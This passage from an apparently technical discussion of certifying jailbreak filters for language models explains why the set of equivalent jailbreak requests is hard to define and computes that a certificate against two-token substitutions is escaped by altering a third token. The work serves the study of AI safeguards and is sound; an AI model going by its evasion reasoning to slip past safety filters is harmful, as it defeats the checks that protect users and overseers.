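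Jailbreaks often have no original prompt either, because the attacker can write the entire text, whereas someone who alters a photograph starts from an image with a known label. To cover jailbreaks, the set U(x) would have to contain every way of making the same request, including in code, as part of a story or spread over several messages. People would disagree about which texts belong in it. For a model that writes answers instead of assigning labels, they would also have to agree on which answers count as failures.

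The number of possible prompts is a smaller problem. If a prompt has 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and the attacker can replace any two of them from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 1.9 trillion variants. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 41, compared with roughly 12,600 for the perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, and the 2026 sample-size bounds don't depend on the number of perturbations. A developer could certify a filter against all such replacements and apply the held-out calculation to the result. The guarantee would cover only those replacements, so an attacker could avoid it by replacing a third token.
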